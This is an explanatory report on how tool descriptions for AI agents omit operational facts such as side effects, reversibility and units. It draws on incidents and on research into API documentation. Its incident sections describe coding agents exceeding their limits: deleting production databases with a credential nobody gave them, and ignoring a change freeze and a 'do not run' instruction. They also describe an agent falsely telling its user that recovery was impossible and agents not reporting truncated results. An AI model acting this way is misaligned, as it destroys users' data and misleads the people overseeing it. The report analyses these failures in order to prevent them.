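# Unstated operational knowledge in tool descriptions for AI agents

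## What is an agent told about a tool, and what can be left out?

An AI agent is a language model set inside a program that can take actions, such as looking up an order, editing a file or issuing a refund. The model itself only produces text, so it acts by requesting tools, which are operations outside the model like a database query or a payment. It learns what a tool does mostly from the tool description, a short text that a developer wrote in advance. The description is part of the model's context (the text the model works from) and gives the tool's name, its purpose and some notes on its parameters. People who have used the same operation for years usually know much more about it, for example that deleting a customer also ends the customer's subscription, or that submitting the same refund twice pays the customer twice.

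### One call from start to finish

Many tools now reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for offering tools to AI applications. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) names Claude Desktop, Cursor and VS Code among the applications that follow it. In MCP, the server is the program that offers the tools, and the host is the application that runs the model and forwards its calls.

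Suppose a user asks a billing assistant to remove a duplicate entry for a customer named Dana Reyes.

1. The host asks the server for its tools, and the server sends back a definition of each one.
2. The host places these definitions in the model's context, along with the user's request. For models from the AI company Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the programming interface builds them into a special system prompt, the block of instructions that comes before anything the user writes.
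3. The model picks a tool and writes a call, which is just the tool's name and a set of arguments in a fixed format.
4. The host forwards the call, and the server runs the operation.
5. The result goes back to the host, which adds it to the context. The model then writes another call or answers the user.

The model never sees the code behind the tool. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, it receives only the schema and the result. If a line in that code cancels subscriptions, the model has no way to find it.

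The server also has only part of the information. Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation, which stays with the host. The server's developer therefore knows the facts about the deletion but not why anyone wants it. The model is given the reason, but it has only the facts that the developer thought to write down.

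Here is an invented definition of the kind a server might send in step 1:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_customer",
  "description": "Deletes a customer from the billing system.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "customer_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "The customer's ID"
      }
    },
    "required": ["customer_id"]
  },
  "annotations": { "destructiveHint": true }
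}
```

| Part | What the model can learn from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `name` | An operation exists that deletes customers | Whether "delete" means hide, archive or erase |
| `description` | The operation acts on the billing system | What else disappears, and whether anyone can bring it back |
| `inputSchema` | A call needs one piece of text called `customer_id` | Which of two similar customers is the right one, and whether the ID belongs to a test system or the live one |
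| `annotations` | That the tool may destroy something, if the host passes the label on | What it destroys |

The `inputSchema` field is the tool schema, a machine-readable list of the tool's parameters and their types. Software can use it to reject a call that lacks a required customer ID, but not a call with a well-formed ID for the wrong customer. Annotations are optional labels, and under the Model Context Protocol specification, applications must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

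*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tool description both specifies the tool's behaviour, as a software requirement would, and serves as a prompt that steers the model. The paper reports at least one defect in 97.1% of the 856 descriptions rated. Nothing in the invented one-sentence description is false, but it would be a fair summary of real operations that behave quite differently. Stripe's *Delete a customer* says that deletion at the payment company is permanent and immediately cancels any active subscriptions. Chargebee's *Delete a customer* says that the subscription-billing company schedules the deletion first and completes it a few minutes later. At the newsletter service Buttondown, which has subscribers instead of customers, deletion leaves the person's Stripe subscription running, so the charges presumably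 continue. A model given only the one-sentence description cannot tell which of these behaviours it will trigger.

### Unwritten facts, misplaced facts and skill

Operational knowledge is what an operator must know to use a tool safely: preconditions, scope, side effects, reversibility, repeatability, delays, defaults and permissions. A precondition is something that must be true for a call to be correct or safe. A side effect is a change a call makes to the world, whether or not the user wanted it. Tacit operational knowledge is the part that experienced users rely on but the tool description does not state.

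The term "tacit knowledge" comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who held that people know more than they can tell, such as how to ride a bicycle or recognise a face. If most of what tool descriptions leave out were knowledge of this kind, there would be little point in asking developers to write better descriptions.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins offers a more useful division, into three kinds of knowledge. Somatic knowledge belongs to the body. Collective knowledge, such as a baker's sense of how uneven a loaf may be and still pass, belongs to a society. Relational knowledge is "tacit for no deep reason". Somebody is keeping it secret, or doesn't realise that the other person needs to hear it. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, observes that Collins treats relational knowledge as theoretically less interesting than collective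 knowledge. For tool descriptions, however, relational knowledge matters most, because a developer could easily write it down.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001), an earlier case study, suggests some reasons why developers leave operational knowledge out of tool descriptions. Collins followed physicists trying to repeat a Russian measurement, then about 20 years old, of how long a sapphire crystal rings when struck. No Western laboratory succeeded until 1999, when a Glasgow group did so after exchanging visits with the Russian team. Collins lists several kinds of knowledge that a visit conveys and a paper does not. Papers omit some details because the journal has no room for them. They omit others because the expert doesn't realise that the newcomer needs telling and the newcomer doesn't know what to ask, which Collins calls mismatched salience. Experts also do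 some things without ever having noticed that they matter.

All of this applies to tools. Room is scarce, since tool definitions and results can fill more than 50,000 tokens (word fragments) before an agent reads a request, according to Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*. Mismatched salience is harder to fix. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends describing a tool as you would to a new hire and stating the context you would otherwise assume. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because developers have stopped noticing the context they assume.

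Engineers at Meta (2026) found more than 50 previously undocumented patterns when they used coding agents on one of the company's data pipelines. For example, two configuration modes used different field names for the same operation, and swapping them produced wrong output with no error. Dozens of values were labeled "deprecated" but could never be removed because stored data depended on them.

Other facts are written down, but somewhere the agent (or person) making the call does not look. The cloud-hosting company Railway offered a 48-hour window to undo the deletion of a storage volume, and described it in its documentation on volumes. A customer who had deleted the wrong volume through the programming interface asked for help in a support thread, antjanlaban's *Postgress volume lost* (2026). A Railway employee replied that the window covered only deletions made in the web dashboard. Deletions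 made through the programming interface were immediate and permanent, and a different documentation page did mention that they were permanent.

No tool description can supply skill in Polanyi's sense, such as the ability to judge whether an angry email amounts to a request to close an account. But research on tool descriptions deals mostly with unwritten and misplaced facts, which a description can in principle include.

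### What tends to go missing

A working list follows, with one example for each kind of fact. Examples that name no company are invented.

- Preconditions and the order of calls: Chargebee requires that a customer not belong to an account hierarchy, either as parent or as child, before deletion.
- Scope: `remove_user` might take a person out of one project or out of the whole company.
- Cascading side effects: closing an account also cancels the deliveries already on their way to its owner.
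- Reversibility: a file tool moves documents to a recycle bin in one folder and erases them outright in another.
- Idempotence: setting a customer's address twice does no more than setting it once, while sending a payment twice moves the money twice.
- Delay before a change becomes visible: a new booking takes a minute to show up in searches, so an agent that checks immediately concludes that the booking failed.
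- Units and defaults: an `amount` of 500 means five dollars if the tool counts in cents, and five hundred if it doesn't.
- Limits and cost: a stored shopping basket expires after 24 hours of inactivity, a rule which the Model Context Protocol specification advises developers to state in the description, where the model can see it.
- The authority a credential carries: a Railway customer made an access token for managing web domains, and the same token could delete storage volumes.

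An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, and this determines whether an agent can safely try again after a lost connection. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2024) defines a web request method as idempotent if several identical requests have the same intended effect on the server as one. Under the web's rules, DELETE is idempotent and POST, the usual method for creating things, is not. A service can make a POST safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, an identifier sent with a request so that the service carries it out at most once. A programmer who reads ordinary web documentation therefore gets a clue from the method alone, but an MCP definition doesn't include that clue. The sample tool call in the announcement of MCP's July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) is a POST even though it only runs a search.

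Some omissions do little harm. If the server enforces a rule, a call that breaks it fails, and the error message can supply the missing fact. In the specification's example, the server replies that a departure date must be in the future, and the model corrects the date. But a cascade or a duplicate payment produces no error, because the server treats the call as valid.

### What a person has that the agent may lack

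In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses, causing a 30-hour outage according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent had run into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It then found an access token in an unrelated file. The founder, quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, didn't know that this token, which was for web domains, could delete anything. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the hosting company Railway's account that the deletion ran immediately and cascaded, making the backups look unavailable too. Railway later recovered the data. The agent had sent its request from the command line, a general-purpose tool whose description can't cover every service it can reach.

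A person doing the same job would have had several chances to stop. The dashboard required confirmation before deleting the volume and kept it for 48 hours afterward. People also tend to know which system is live. Abdelwahab notes that a human distinguishes "production" from "staging" (a rehearsal copy) even when the programming interface treats them alike. Confirmation prompts are common in software made for people. Stripe's command-line *delete* shows one unless the user sets a flag to skip it, and an agent working unattended has an obvious reason to set that flag.

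*Agents Don't Magically Understand Your API* (Lane, 2026) describes a new engineer who gets stuck and asks the one person who still remembers how the billing system works. That person probably also remembers the last time it broke. An agent that starts each task with a fresh context has neither the colleague nor the memory, unless someone has given it access to a substitute.

The contrast between people and agents is not absolute, since the Railway customer in the support thread reported deleting the wrong volume without an agent. A host can also have a person review an agent's calls, and the MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to deny them. But an approver who sees only `delete_customer` and an ID has little more information than the model had.

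### What the model already knows

Models are trained on a great deal of public documentation, so for a service as well known as Stripe, a model may have learned about the cancelled subscriptions even if the description doesn't mention them. For a few common operations, such as running shell commands and editing files, Anthropic publishes standard schemas and has trained its Claude models on thousands of successful runs with them. Anthropic reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing.

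Extra text can make an agent perform worse. Meta discusses research in which AI-generated context files lowered agents' success rates on well-known open-source code, and argues that the models already knew that code from training, so the files were noise. This explanation suits Meta, which had just built 59 such files for its own pipeline. But it is plausible, because a private codebase does not appear in public training data.

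Training leaves surprising gaps. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* mentions that Claude did not know enough about Claude Code, the company's own coding product, to answer users' questions about it. Knowledge from training also goes out of date. Within days of the PocketOS deletion, Railway changed its programming interface so that deleted volumes stay recoverable for 48 hours, and a model that learned the old behaviour is now wrong about it. A subtler risk is that a model that knows Stripe well might assume the invented `delete_customer` also stops the subscription, when the service behind the tool behaves like Buttondown.

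### Harmful calls and failed tasks

A harmful call makes a change the user did not want or would not have approved, such as a change to the wrong target, a duplicate payment or an unapproved deletion. Because this depends on the user's wishes, the same deletion can be harmful in one conversation and right in another.

A tool call can do harm even when a test counts the task as a success. Take Dana Reyes again, who appears twice in the billing system. Suppose that deleting a customer also cancels their active subscription, as it does in Stripe, and that the agent deletes the entry with the subscription because it takes that entry for the duplicate. The server reports success, one entry remains, and the agent tells the user that the job is done. A test that counts the remaining entries would pass this run and raise the agent's task success rate, the share of test tasks it completes correctly,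 even though the agent ended Dana's subscription without being asked to.

Conversely, an agent that notices the subscription and stops to ask has damaged nothing, but an automatic test with nobody there to answer may well mark it as a failure because the task is unfinished.

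## How does a missing fact lead to a wrong call?

A model that lacks a fact about a tool can ask the user, or look the fact up if it has a way to search. Often it does neither, but it still has to fill every required argument, so it guesses. A guessed value looks the same in the call as one taken from the description, and a wrong guess produces an error message only if the server checks for that mistake.

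### Four routes from gap to error

Suppose a user asks for a $50 refund, and the refund tool's description doesn't give the unit of `amount`. The model fills in a plausible unit. If it assumes dollars and the tool uses cents, it writes 50, the customer gets 50 cents, and the server returns no error. If it assumes cents and the tool uses dollars, it writes 5000, and a server that compares refunds with the original charge will reject the call.

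A model can also misuse one application programming interface (API), the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs, by treating it like a similar one. Deleting a storage volume, which is roughly a virtual disk, looks much the same at any hosting company. Railway now keeps a deleted volume for 48 hours, but according to DigitalOcean's *How to Detach and Delete Volumes*, customers there cannot undo a deletion. An agent that applies Railway's rules at DigitalOcean would therefore treat a permanent deletion as reversible. Error messages catch simpler mistakes, such as using the other company's name for a required parameter, but they don't catch this one because the deletion succeeds at both companies.

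An agent may also guess wrongly from a tool's name. The name `volume_backup` suggests a copy that outlives the original. Glama's *volume_delete*, an entry in a public directory of MCP servers, shows a third-party tool for deleting Railway volumes, and the tool's description advises agents to use `volume_backup` first. But Railway's *Backups* warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and Railway's Postgres guide explains that backups protect against data mistakes, not against deleting the volume. If `volume_backup` makes Railway's ordinary kind of backup, an agent that followed the advice would take a backup, delete the volume and lose both (now after a delay). Neither call would produce an error. The advice is arguably worse than none, since it makes the deletion look safe.

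The last route starts after a call returns, when the agent mistakes a partial result for a complete one. A search tool might return the first 100 of 900 active customers. If the agent has been told to close every account that isn't on the active list, it will close 800 active accounts. The search produces no error, because returning one page at a time is normal. A careful developer includes a total count or a marker for further pages in the response, which gives the agent a chance to notice that the list is incomplete.

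### Too many share prices

Hasan and colleagues open their study of tool descriptions with a case in which the model falls back on a default. The engineer in the case is invented, but the tool is real, and they describe the failure as common in real deployments. The tool, `get_historical_stock_prices`, fetches share prices from Yahoo Finance. Its description lists eleven valid values for the `period` parameter, from one day to "max", and gives "start and end" as the alternative. It does not define start or end as parameters or specify a date format.

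1. A user asks what happened to a share around last March.
2. The model needs a window of a few weeks. The only parameter for time that it can fill with confidence is `period`, which counts back from the present.
3. It picks a period that reaches March with plenty to spare. In the story, the team's logs show windows of several years.
4. The server returns every price in the window. A year has about 250 trading days, so at one price a day, two years come to about 500 rows for a question that needed perhaps 20.
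5. The rows go into the model's context, and the user waits longer for a more expensive answer.

No error appears, and the answer may well be correct. Alex's team finds the problem only because responses slow down and costs rise.

A model that relied on the stray phrase would have sent `start` and `end` anyway. A strict server would reject the unrecognised arguments, exposing the gap immediately. A lenient one would ignore them and return prices for the default period, the most recent month, and the model might then present those prices as March's.

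In the story, the team switches to a modified copy of the server that has explicit `start_date` and `end_date` arguments in the form yyyy-mm-dd, and the model starts requesting narrow date ranges. The modified copy changed the tool's arguments, although Hasan and colleagues present this as a small change to a description. The original description's mention of start and end dates probably came from the underlying Python library, yfinance, whose *PriceHistory class* page documents `start` and `end` as parameters of a library function. The description of a similar tool, in Glama's *get_historical_stock_prices*, also offers start and end dates, but that tool's schema has only the ticker symbol, the period and the interval. If the original tool has the same schema, the model could reach last March only by requesting a long period, and a better description could at most have made clear that the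 tool doesn't take dates.

### Silent failures in scientific tools

Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, count a failure as silent when the call appears to succeed, the information returned is incomplete, altered or ambiguous for the task, and nothing adequately warns the agent or the user. They looked for such failures in ToolUniverse, a collection of tools that connects agents to scientific databases. Information from a database passes through two layers before it reaches the agent: the database's own API and a wrapper, the small program that presents the API as a tool.

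The researchers sampled 63 databases and similar resources, then chose 15 for close study, which had 104 tools between them. An AI coding agent read the documentation, release notes and bug reports for each resource and proposed places where the website, the API and the wrapper seemed to disagree. Each proposed disagreement became a test query with real identifiers, which went to a second agent running a small Gemini model. The queries did not hint that anything might be missing. If the first run showed the suspected failure, the second agent ran four more queries. Otherwise, it ran two more. The coding agent judged the runs, and two of the researchers then checked the results for the 15 resources by hand and repeated the calls.

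They sorted the failures by where each one began.

| Class of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool limitation | The database itself lacks or blurs the information | ChIP-Atlas files a chemically modified protein under the name of the unmodified one |
| API gap | The website has a feature that the API lacks entirely | ChIP-Atlas offers one type of comparison only on its website |
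| API partial gap | The API covers only part of what the website shows | AMPSphere's website predicts whether a peptide damages red blood cells, and its API omits the prediction |
| Wrapper gap | The API has a feature that no wrapper passes on | AMPSphere's overall statistics, such as the number of peptide families |
| Wrapper partial gap | The wrapper drops some of what the API returns | Scores for the quality of a genome in BV-BRC |
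| Agent usability gap | The agent receives the output but cannot use it | None confirmed |
| Agent interpretation gap | The agent misreads what it receives | A ChIP-Atlas score of 500 taken for a raw count |

The hand check confirmed 91 failures in 198 test cases. Of these, 52 came from the API layer, 25 from the wrapper, and 11 from either the databases themselves or the agent's misreadings. The other three had no clear origin. The most common problem was missing data or fields (38 occurrences), followed by trouble with searching, filtering or ranking (20).

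All four routes appear in the results. The agent misread the ChIP-Atlas score by relying on a plausible default. The score is documented as −10 × log₁₀(q), where q measures how likely the finding is to be a false alarm, so a score of 500 means a q of 10⁻⁵⁰. With CTIS, the European register of clinical trials, the agent carried over a habit from the website by assuming that the API's search worked the same way. When asked for trials with "FDAAA 801 violations" (breaches of a US law on reporting trial results), the agent searched ClinicalTrials.gov for that whole phrase, but the term the site recognises is "FDAAA 801". The search returned nothing, which is easy to read as meaning that no such trials exist. A search of EMDB, an archive of more than 61,000 entries from electron microscopy, returns at most 1,000 rows, so an agent with a broad question may see less than 2% of the archive.

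Singh and colleagues also noticed that the agent generally reported obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often did not mention that a result might have been cut short.

The researchers tested places where the documents already suggested trouble, and they warn against treating the resulting proportion of failures, 91 out of 198 (46%), as typical of scientific tools. The paper is also inconsistent about how they chose the 15 resources. One passage describes them as picked for their documented candidate failures, and another as random. The breakdown by layer is uncertain too. For example, a field that a wrapper leaves out is listed at one point under agent misinterpretation. The audit does establish that such failures are easy to find in working tools if someone looks for them.

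These tools mostly look things up, so a missing fact leads to a wrong conclusion rather than a harmful call. Better descriptions would fix only some of these failures. Stating that EMDB searches return at most 1,000 entries would help, but a description can't restore the quality scores that the BV-BRC wrapper drops.

### The PocketOS deletion

The loss of PocketOS's production database in April 2026 shows the damage a wrong guess can do when a tool can delete data. In the fullest account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, describes an agent working on a routine task in staging. The agent was in the coding program Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

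1. After the credential mismatch, the agent decided to delete a Railway volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It went looking for an access token and found the one that Crane had created for managing web domains.
2. It sent Railway's API a `volumeDelete` request containing the token and a volume ID.
3. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume at once, with no confirmation step. Crane puts the whole thing at nine seconds.
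4. The volume's backups disappeared too. The most recent copy that Crane could restore was three months old.

Most businesses that use PocketOS rent out cars. The next morning, people arrived to collect their cars, and the businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from Stripe payments, calendars and emails. Some newer customers no longer had an account in the restored database, although Stripe was still billing them.

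Press reports disagree about the date of the deletion. Crane wrote in his post that it happened "yesterday afternoon" and also that it happened on a Friday. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) dates the post to 25 April, which puts the deletion on 24 April. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* give the same date. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

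Railway's account, by Abdelwahab, matches Crane's on the order of events and differs on the token and the backups. Crane writes that every Railway token has complete authority. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered narrower tokens, for a single workspace or project or even one environment within a project, and that this one had the widest scope available. He concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave out too much access. Both may have a point. Abdelwahab's narrower tokens limit where a token works, and apparently not which operations it allows. A token that could manage domains for the production environment could presumably have deleted the production volume as well. (He also describes finer permissions, but for third-party applications that sign in on a user's behalf.)

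Crane complains that Railway stored the backups in the same volume as the data, so one deletion removed both. Abdelwahab writes that the backups looked unavailable and that Railway also keeps separate disaster copies off-site. The recovery suggests he is right that the data still existed somewhere. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

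Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April message announcing that Railway had recovered the data. According to TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'*, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped restore it within an hour. Presumably the hour is counted from when Cooper stepped in, since the deletion was by then about three days old.

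Railway extended the 48-hour undo window to its API in the week of its *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), dated 1 May. It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to review how it presents token scopes.

The new delay created another missing fact, because the success message for a deletion didn't mention it. *Detached volumes can't be deleted* (meirelon, 2026) describes a customer who deleted an unused volume in August 2026 and got a success message, but still saw the volume on the list. The customer tried five ways of removing it before asking for help. Railway's support bot explained that the first deletion had worked and that the volume was waiting out its 48 hours. The customer replied that the words "queued for deletion" would have ended the search at the first attempt. *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (alfer-svg, 2026) reports the same confusion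 that month. That user attached the volume to a throwaway service and deleted the service, in a project that also held a live production database. An agent that kept escalating like this could put live data at risk.

### Would a better description have prevented it?

At least four facts were missing at the moment of the call, and they don't all matter equally.

| Missing fact | Where it stood in April 2026 | Likely effect of putting it in front of the agent |
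|---|---|---|
| The volume held production data | Nothing in the delete request showed it | Large, if the agent really believed it was working on staging |
| The API had no 48-hour undo window | The API guide called deletion permanent, and another page described the dashboard's window | Uncertain, since nothing shows that the agent was counting on an undo |
| The backups would go too | A caveat at the end of the page on backups | Uncertain for the agent, but useful to Crane, who could have kept a copy elsewhere |
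| The token covered the whole account | No warning when Crane created it, by Crane's account | Small for the agent, which was looking for a token that worked, and large for Crane |

The first fact is the best candidate for a better description. Ten days before the deletion, Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguished a volume from a "volume instance", which is a volume in a specific environment. The delete request takes a volume ID. If one volume can have instances in both staging and production, deleting it would plausibly remove both, and a reader could work this out from the guide with some effort. But the guide's entry on deletion doesn't mention environments. One added sentence there would have addressed the exact mistake that the agent later described. It would have been better still for the server's reply to name the affected environment before anything was deleted.

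In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), Antipov (2026) reports that the newer Claude Opus 5 also confused a production environment with a test one in July 2026, and that backups saved only part of the data.

The token row shows that people read descriptions too. Crane writes that PocketOS would never have stored the token had anyone there known what it could do. If so, a warning on the page where Crane created the token would have prevented the deletion, or at least kept it from happening this way, even if the agent never saw the warning.

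A better tool description might never have reached the agent, however. Railway already had an MCP server with a fixed set of tools, short-lived tokens and a step in which the user chooses which projects to expose. It also had its own assistant, which holds destructive changes for the user to review. The PocketOS agent used neither and worked from the command line, so any warning in the description of an MCP tool would have sat unread. Abdelwahab argues that with predefined tools an agent can't go rogue. That is true only of an agent that has no other route, and this one had a command line and had found a token. (Crane, for his part, distrusts the MCP server because he believes it rests on the same system of permissions.)

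Eleven days earlier, on 13 April, a customer called antjanlaban sent the same `volumeDelete` request to settle a conflict between two volumes, and deleted the wrong one. The customer meant to delete one of the volumes and was entitled to, but didn't know which one held the data or whether a mistake could be undone. Clearer text at the point of deletion would have had a fair chance of helping.

The PocketOS agent first made two mistakes that missing knowledge about Railway's volumes doesn't explain. It treated a login failure in staging as a reason to delete storage, and it used a credential that nobody had given it for the job. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* quotes Crane's reply to critics who suggested that PocketOS had granted the agent too much access: "Didn't give it access, it found it". An agent could believe that a deletion would stay within staging and still recognise that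 deleting things was not part of its task. The missing knowledge did make the outcome much worse than the agent may have expected.

### The agent's own explanation

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent answered that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and that it hadn't checked whether environments shared the volume or read Railway's documentation. It added that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane and much of the press treated this answer as a confession.

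Parts of the answer can be checked against a session log, which would show whether the agent had opened the documentation or looked up the volume's environment. The claim that it had assumed the deletion would stay within staging is harder to verify, because it concerns a reason and the model wrote it afterwards. By then its context contained the deletion, the rules and a question from an owner who had just lost a database. A language model can write a fluent, contrite explanation from that material whether or not the explanation matches what caused the call. Live Science also points to research in which agents behave sycophantically toward their users. Reasoning written before the call would be better evidence, though still not conclusive, and Crane's post contains none.

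The agent may have confessed to too much. The rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user explicitly asks for them. Read literally, the rule doesn't cover a request to Railway's API. Most people would see that its purpose covers deleting a database, and the agent argued as much when Crane questioned it, but its answer doesn't show whether it had connected the rule with the deletion at the time.

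### Told, but not followed

An earlier incident is a clearer example of an agent not following an instruction it had. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an AI coding agent from Replit and had declared a freeze on all changes. Fortune reported that month that the agent deleted a live database anyway, with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent did not need to know about environments, tokens or backups to follow an instruction to change nothing. The freeze was already a sufficient reason not to run a deletion, though a better description of the database tool could have added detail about what a deletion does.

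Replit responded mostly by changing the system. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss code but not change it. With the databases separate, a development agent should no longer be able to reach the live data, even if it ignores a freeze.

After the deletion, the agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation* that Lemkin tried one anyway and got the data back. Fortune's report leaves open whether the agent made the claim up or didn't know what recovery options it had. Either way, the error could have done more lasting damage than the deletion, because a user who believed the agent would have given up on data that could still be recovered.

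In another case Crane lists, from December 2025, a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction but then ran more commands. A Cursor employee publicly admitted a critical bug in how the product enforced its planning mode. Software was supposed to stop the agent from running commands in that mode, and rewording the instruction would not have fixed the bug.

In principle, an investigator can tell the two kinds of failure apart by checking what was in the model's context when it wrote the call. If the fact or rule was absent, adding it might help. If it was present, more text probably won't help, and a restriction in the software is a better option. Crane concludes the same about system prompts. Many real cases fall in between, because following a rule often takes a fact that the rule doesn't supply. An agent firmly told never to touch production can still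 delete a production volume if the only information it has about the volume is an ID beginning `3d2c42fb`.

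## What has research on API documentation and API misuse found?

Programmers had this problem long before agents did. A programmer who uses a library (a collection of ready-made code) usually works from its documentation and rarely reads the code inside. Researchers have studied the problems this causes since the 1990s. Their findings apply only partly to agents, mainly because a programmer can usually test a call before it has real effects.

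### What programmers find missing

Robillard and DeLine (2010), in *A field study of API learning obstacles*, asked Microsoft developers what had made their most recently learned API hard to learn. Of the 80 who answered, 50 named documentation, code examples or other learning materials, and 36 named the design of the API itself. The researchers then interviewed 28 developers and surveyed another 334, who again rated documentation as the most severe obstacle. Missing explanations of how an API works as a whole bothered them more than missing details about single operations. Years of experience made no detectable difference.

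In the interviews, several developers complained about hidden behaviour. One team lead argued that to use an API, you need to know that a single call will create five threads and start other processes. An architect's team was convinced that its program had terrible memory leaks, searched the API's source code for them, and learned that the behaviour was normal. The same architect described a behaviour that you could find in the documentation afterwards but couldn't have predicted from it.

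In *How API Documentation Fails*, Uddin and Robillard (2015) sorted complaints about documentation into ten problems. They collected examples of bad documentation from 69 software professionals at IBM, then asked 254 others how often they had met each problem and how much trouble it had caused. Ambiguity, incompleteness and incorrectness ranked worst. Incorrect documentation was rare, but people who met it tended to lose a lot of time or give up on the API. One respondent used a scheduler whose documentation described its input as a Unix crontab, a well-known notation for repeating jobs. The scheduler supported only part of that notation, so users who trusted the documentation could write valid crontab entries that would fail.

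Ambiguity may well be worse for a model than for a person. Respondents reported being confused by ambiguous text, and a confused programmer knows that something needs checking, but a model can settle on one reading and write the call without checking it.

Uddin and Robillard also point out that the worst documentation problems take the most expertise to fix, because completing or correcting the text requires deep knowledge of the implementation. Someone who only rewords a tool description can make it clearer, but can't document a side effect they don't know about.

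Both studies rely on what developers at one large company remembered and chose to report. They measure frustration and lost time but don't count incorrect API calls or damage.

### What the documentation contains

Other researchers have read the documentation itself. Monperrus, Eichberg and colleagues (2012), in *What Should Developers Be Aware Of?*, looked for API directives, which they define as natural-language statements that make developers aware of constraints and guidelines for using an API. They analysed 4,561 entries from three sets of Java libraries and sorted the directives into 23 kinds. Breaking a directive can have quite different consequences:

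- Many operations require that a parameter not be null (Java's marker for "no value"). A program that breaks this rule usually fails at once, and the developer fixes it.
- Java's `File.delete` requires a directory to be empty. Here the operation itself enforces the rule.
- After calling `File.renameTo`, a program should check the returned value to make sure that the file really has a new name. A program that skips the check carries on regardless.
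- One type of table, `HashedMap`, is unsafe when several threads use it at once. Breaking this rule leads to erratic bugs that are hard to locate.

The researchers also advise against the word "should". "This method should not return null" leaves a programmer unsure whether to handle null, and "should" in a tool description could easily be just as ambiguous for a model.

At least one directive appeared in 66.5% of the entries. This is weak evidence of how common directives are in documentation generally, because the researchers found most of the entries by searching for words such as "must", "only" and "never".

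Maalej and Robillard (2013), in *Patterns of Knowledge in API Reference Documentation*, give a better idea of the proportions. They randomly sampled 5,574 entries from the documentation of Java and .NET, Microsoft's comparable platform. Seventeen trained readers marked which of 12 types of knowledge each entry contained, with two readers per entry. The table shows some results for methods and fields, the individual operations and values a library offers.

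| Type of knowledge | Java entries containing it | .NET entries containing it |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality: what the operation does | 64.0% | 67.6% |
| Directives: what the caller may or may not do | 10.1% | 8.7% |
| Purpose and rationale | 5.5% | 4.9% |
| Code examples | 2.2% | 13.9% |
| Quality and internals, such as performance | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Non-information: uninformative boilerplate | 43.3% | 51.0% |

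So directives appear in about a tenth of these entries, not two-thirds. The readers also used a narrower definition, counting only clear contracts as directives. The entries without directives aren't necessarily deficient, since an operation that returns the length of a list hardly needs one. The study had no way to count directives that were missing but needed.

Non-information includes sentences that merely repeat the operation's name. It often appears alongside useful text, and about a quarter of the Java entries combined it with a description of what the operation does. The invented `delete_customer` description, "Deletes a customer from the billing system", resembles these entries.

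Neither study counts side effects separately, which makes the results harder to apply to agents. Monperrus and colleagues treat most statements about side effects as warnings, not directives, because a directive has to affect what the caller writes. They note that an earlier researcher, Dekel, did count side effects, but they consider this a minor difference. It may be minor for a Java library, but if deleting a customer also cancels the customer's subscription, that is probably the most important thing to know about the operation, even though it doesn't change what the caller writes. A developer who used the 23 kinds as a checklist for tool descriptions would find an entry for null values but none for cascading deletions.

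Robillard and Chhetri observe in *Recommending Reference API Documentation* that useful information can be buried in irrelevant text or attached to a part of the API where readers wouldn't think to look. Railway's documentation of its undo window had this problem.

### How programmers misuse APIs

An API misuse is a use of an API that violates its constraints, for example on the order of calls. *MUBench* (Amann, Nadi and colleagues, 2016) counts forgetting to close a data stream as a misuse, but not querying the wrong database column, because the wrong query breaks no rule of the API. By the same reasoning, an agent that deletes the wrong customer with a valid call has not misused the API, so research on misuse leaves out many harmful calls.

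A missing precondition check is the simplest kind to show. In Java, an iterator steps through a collection one item at a time, and a program has to check that another item exists before asking for it. The customer and orders here are invented:

```java
// Misuse: assumes there is at least one open order
Iterator<Order> orders = customer.openOrders().iterator();
Order first = orders.next();
```

```java
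// Correct: checks first
Iterator<Order> orders = customer.openOrders().iterator();
if (orders.hasNext()) {
    Order first = orders.next();
}
```

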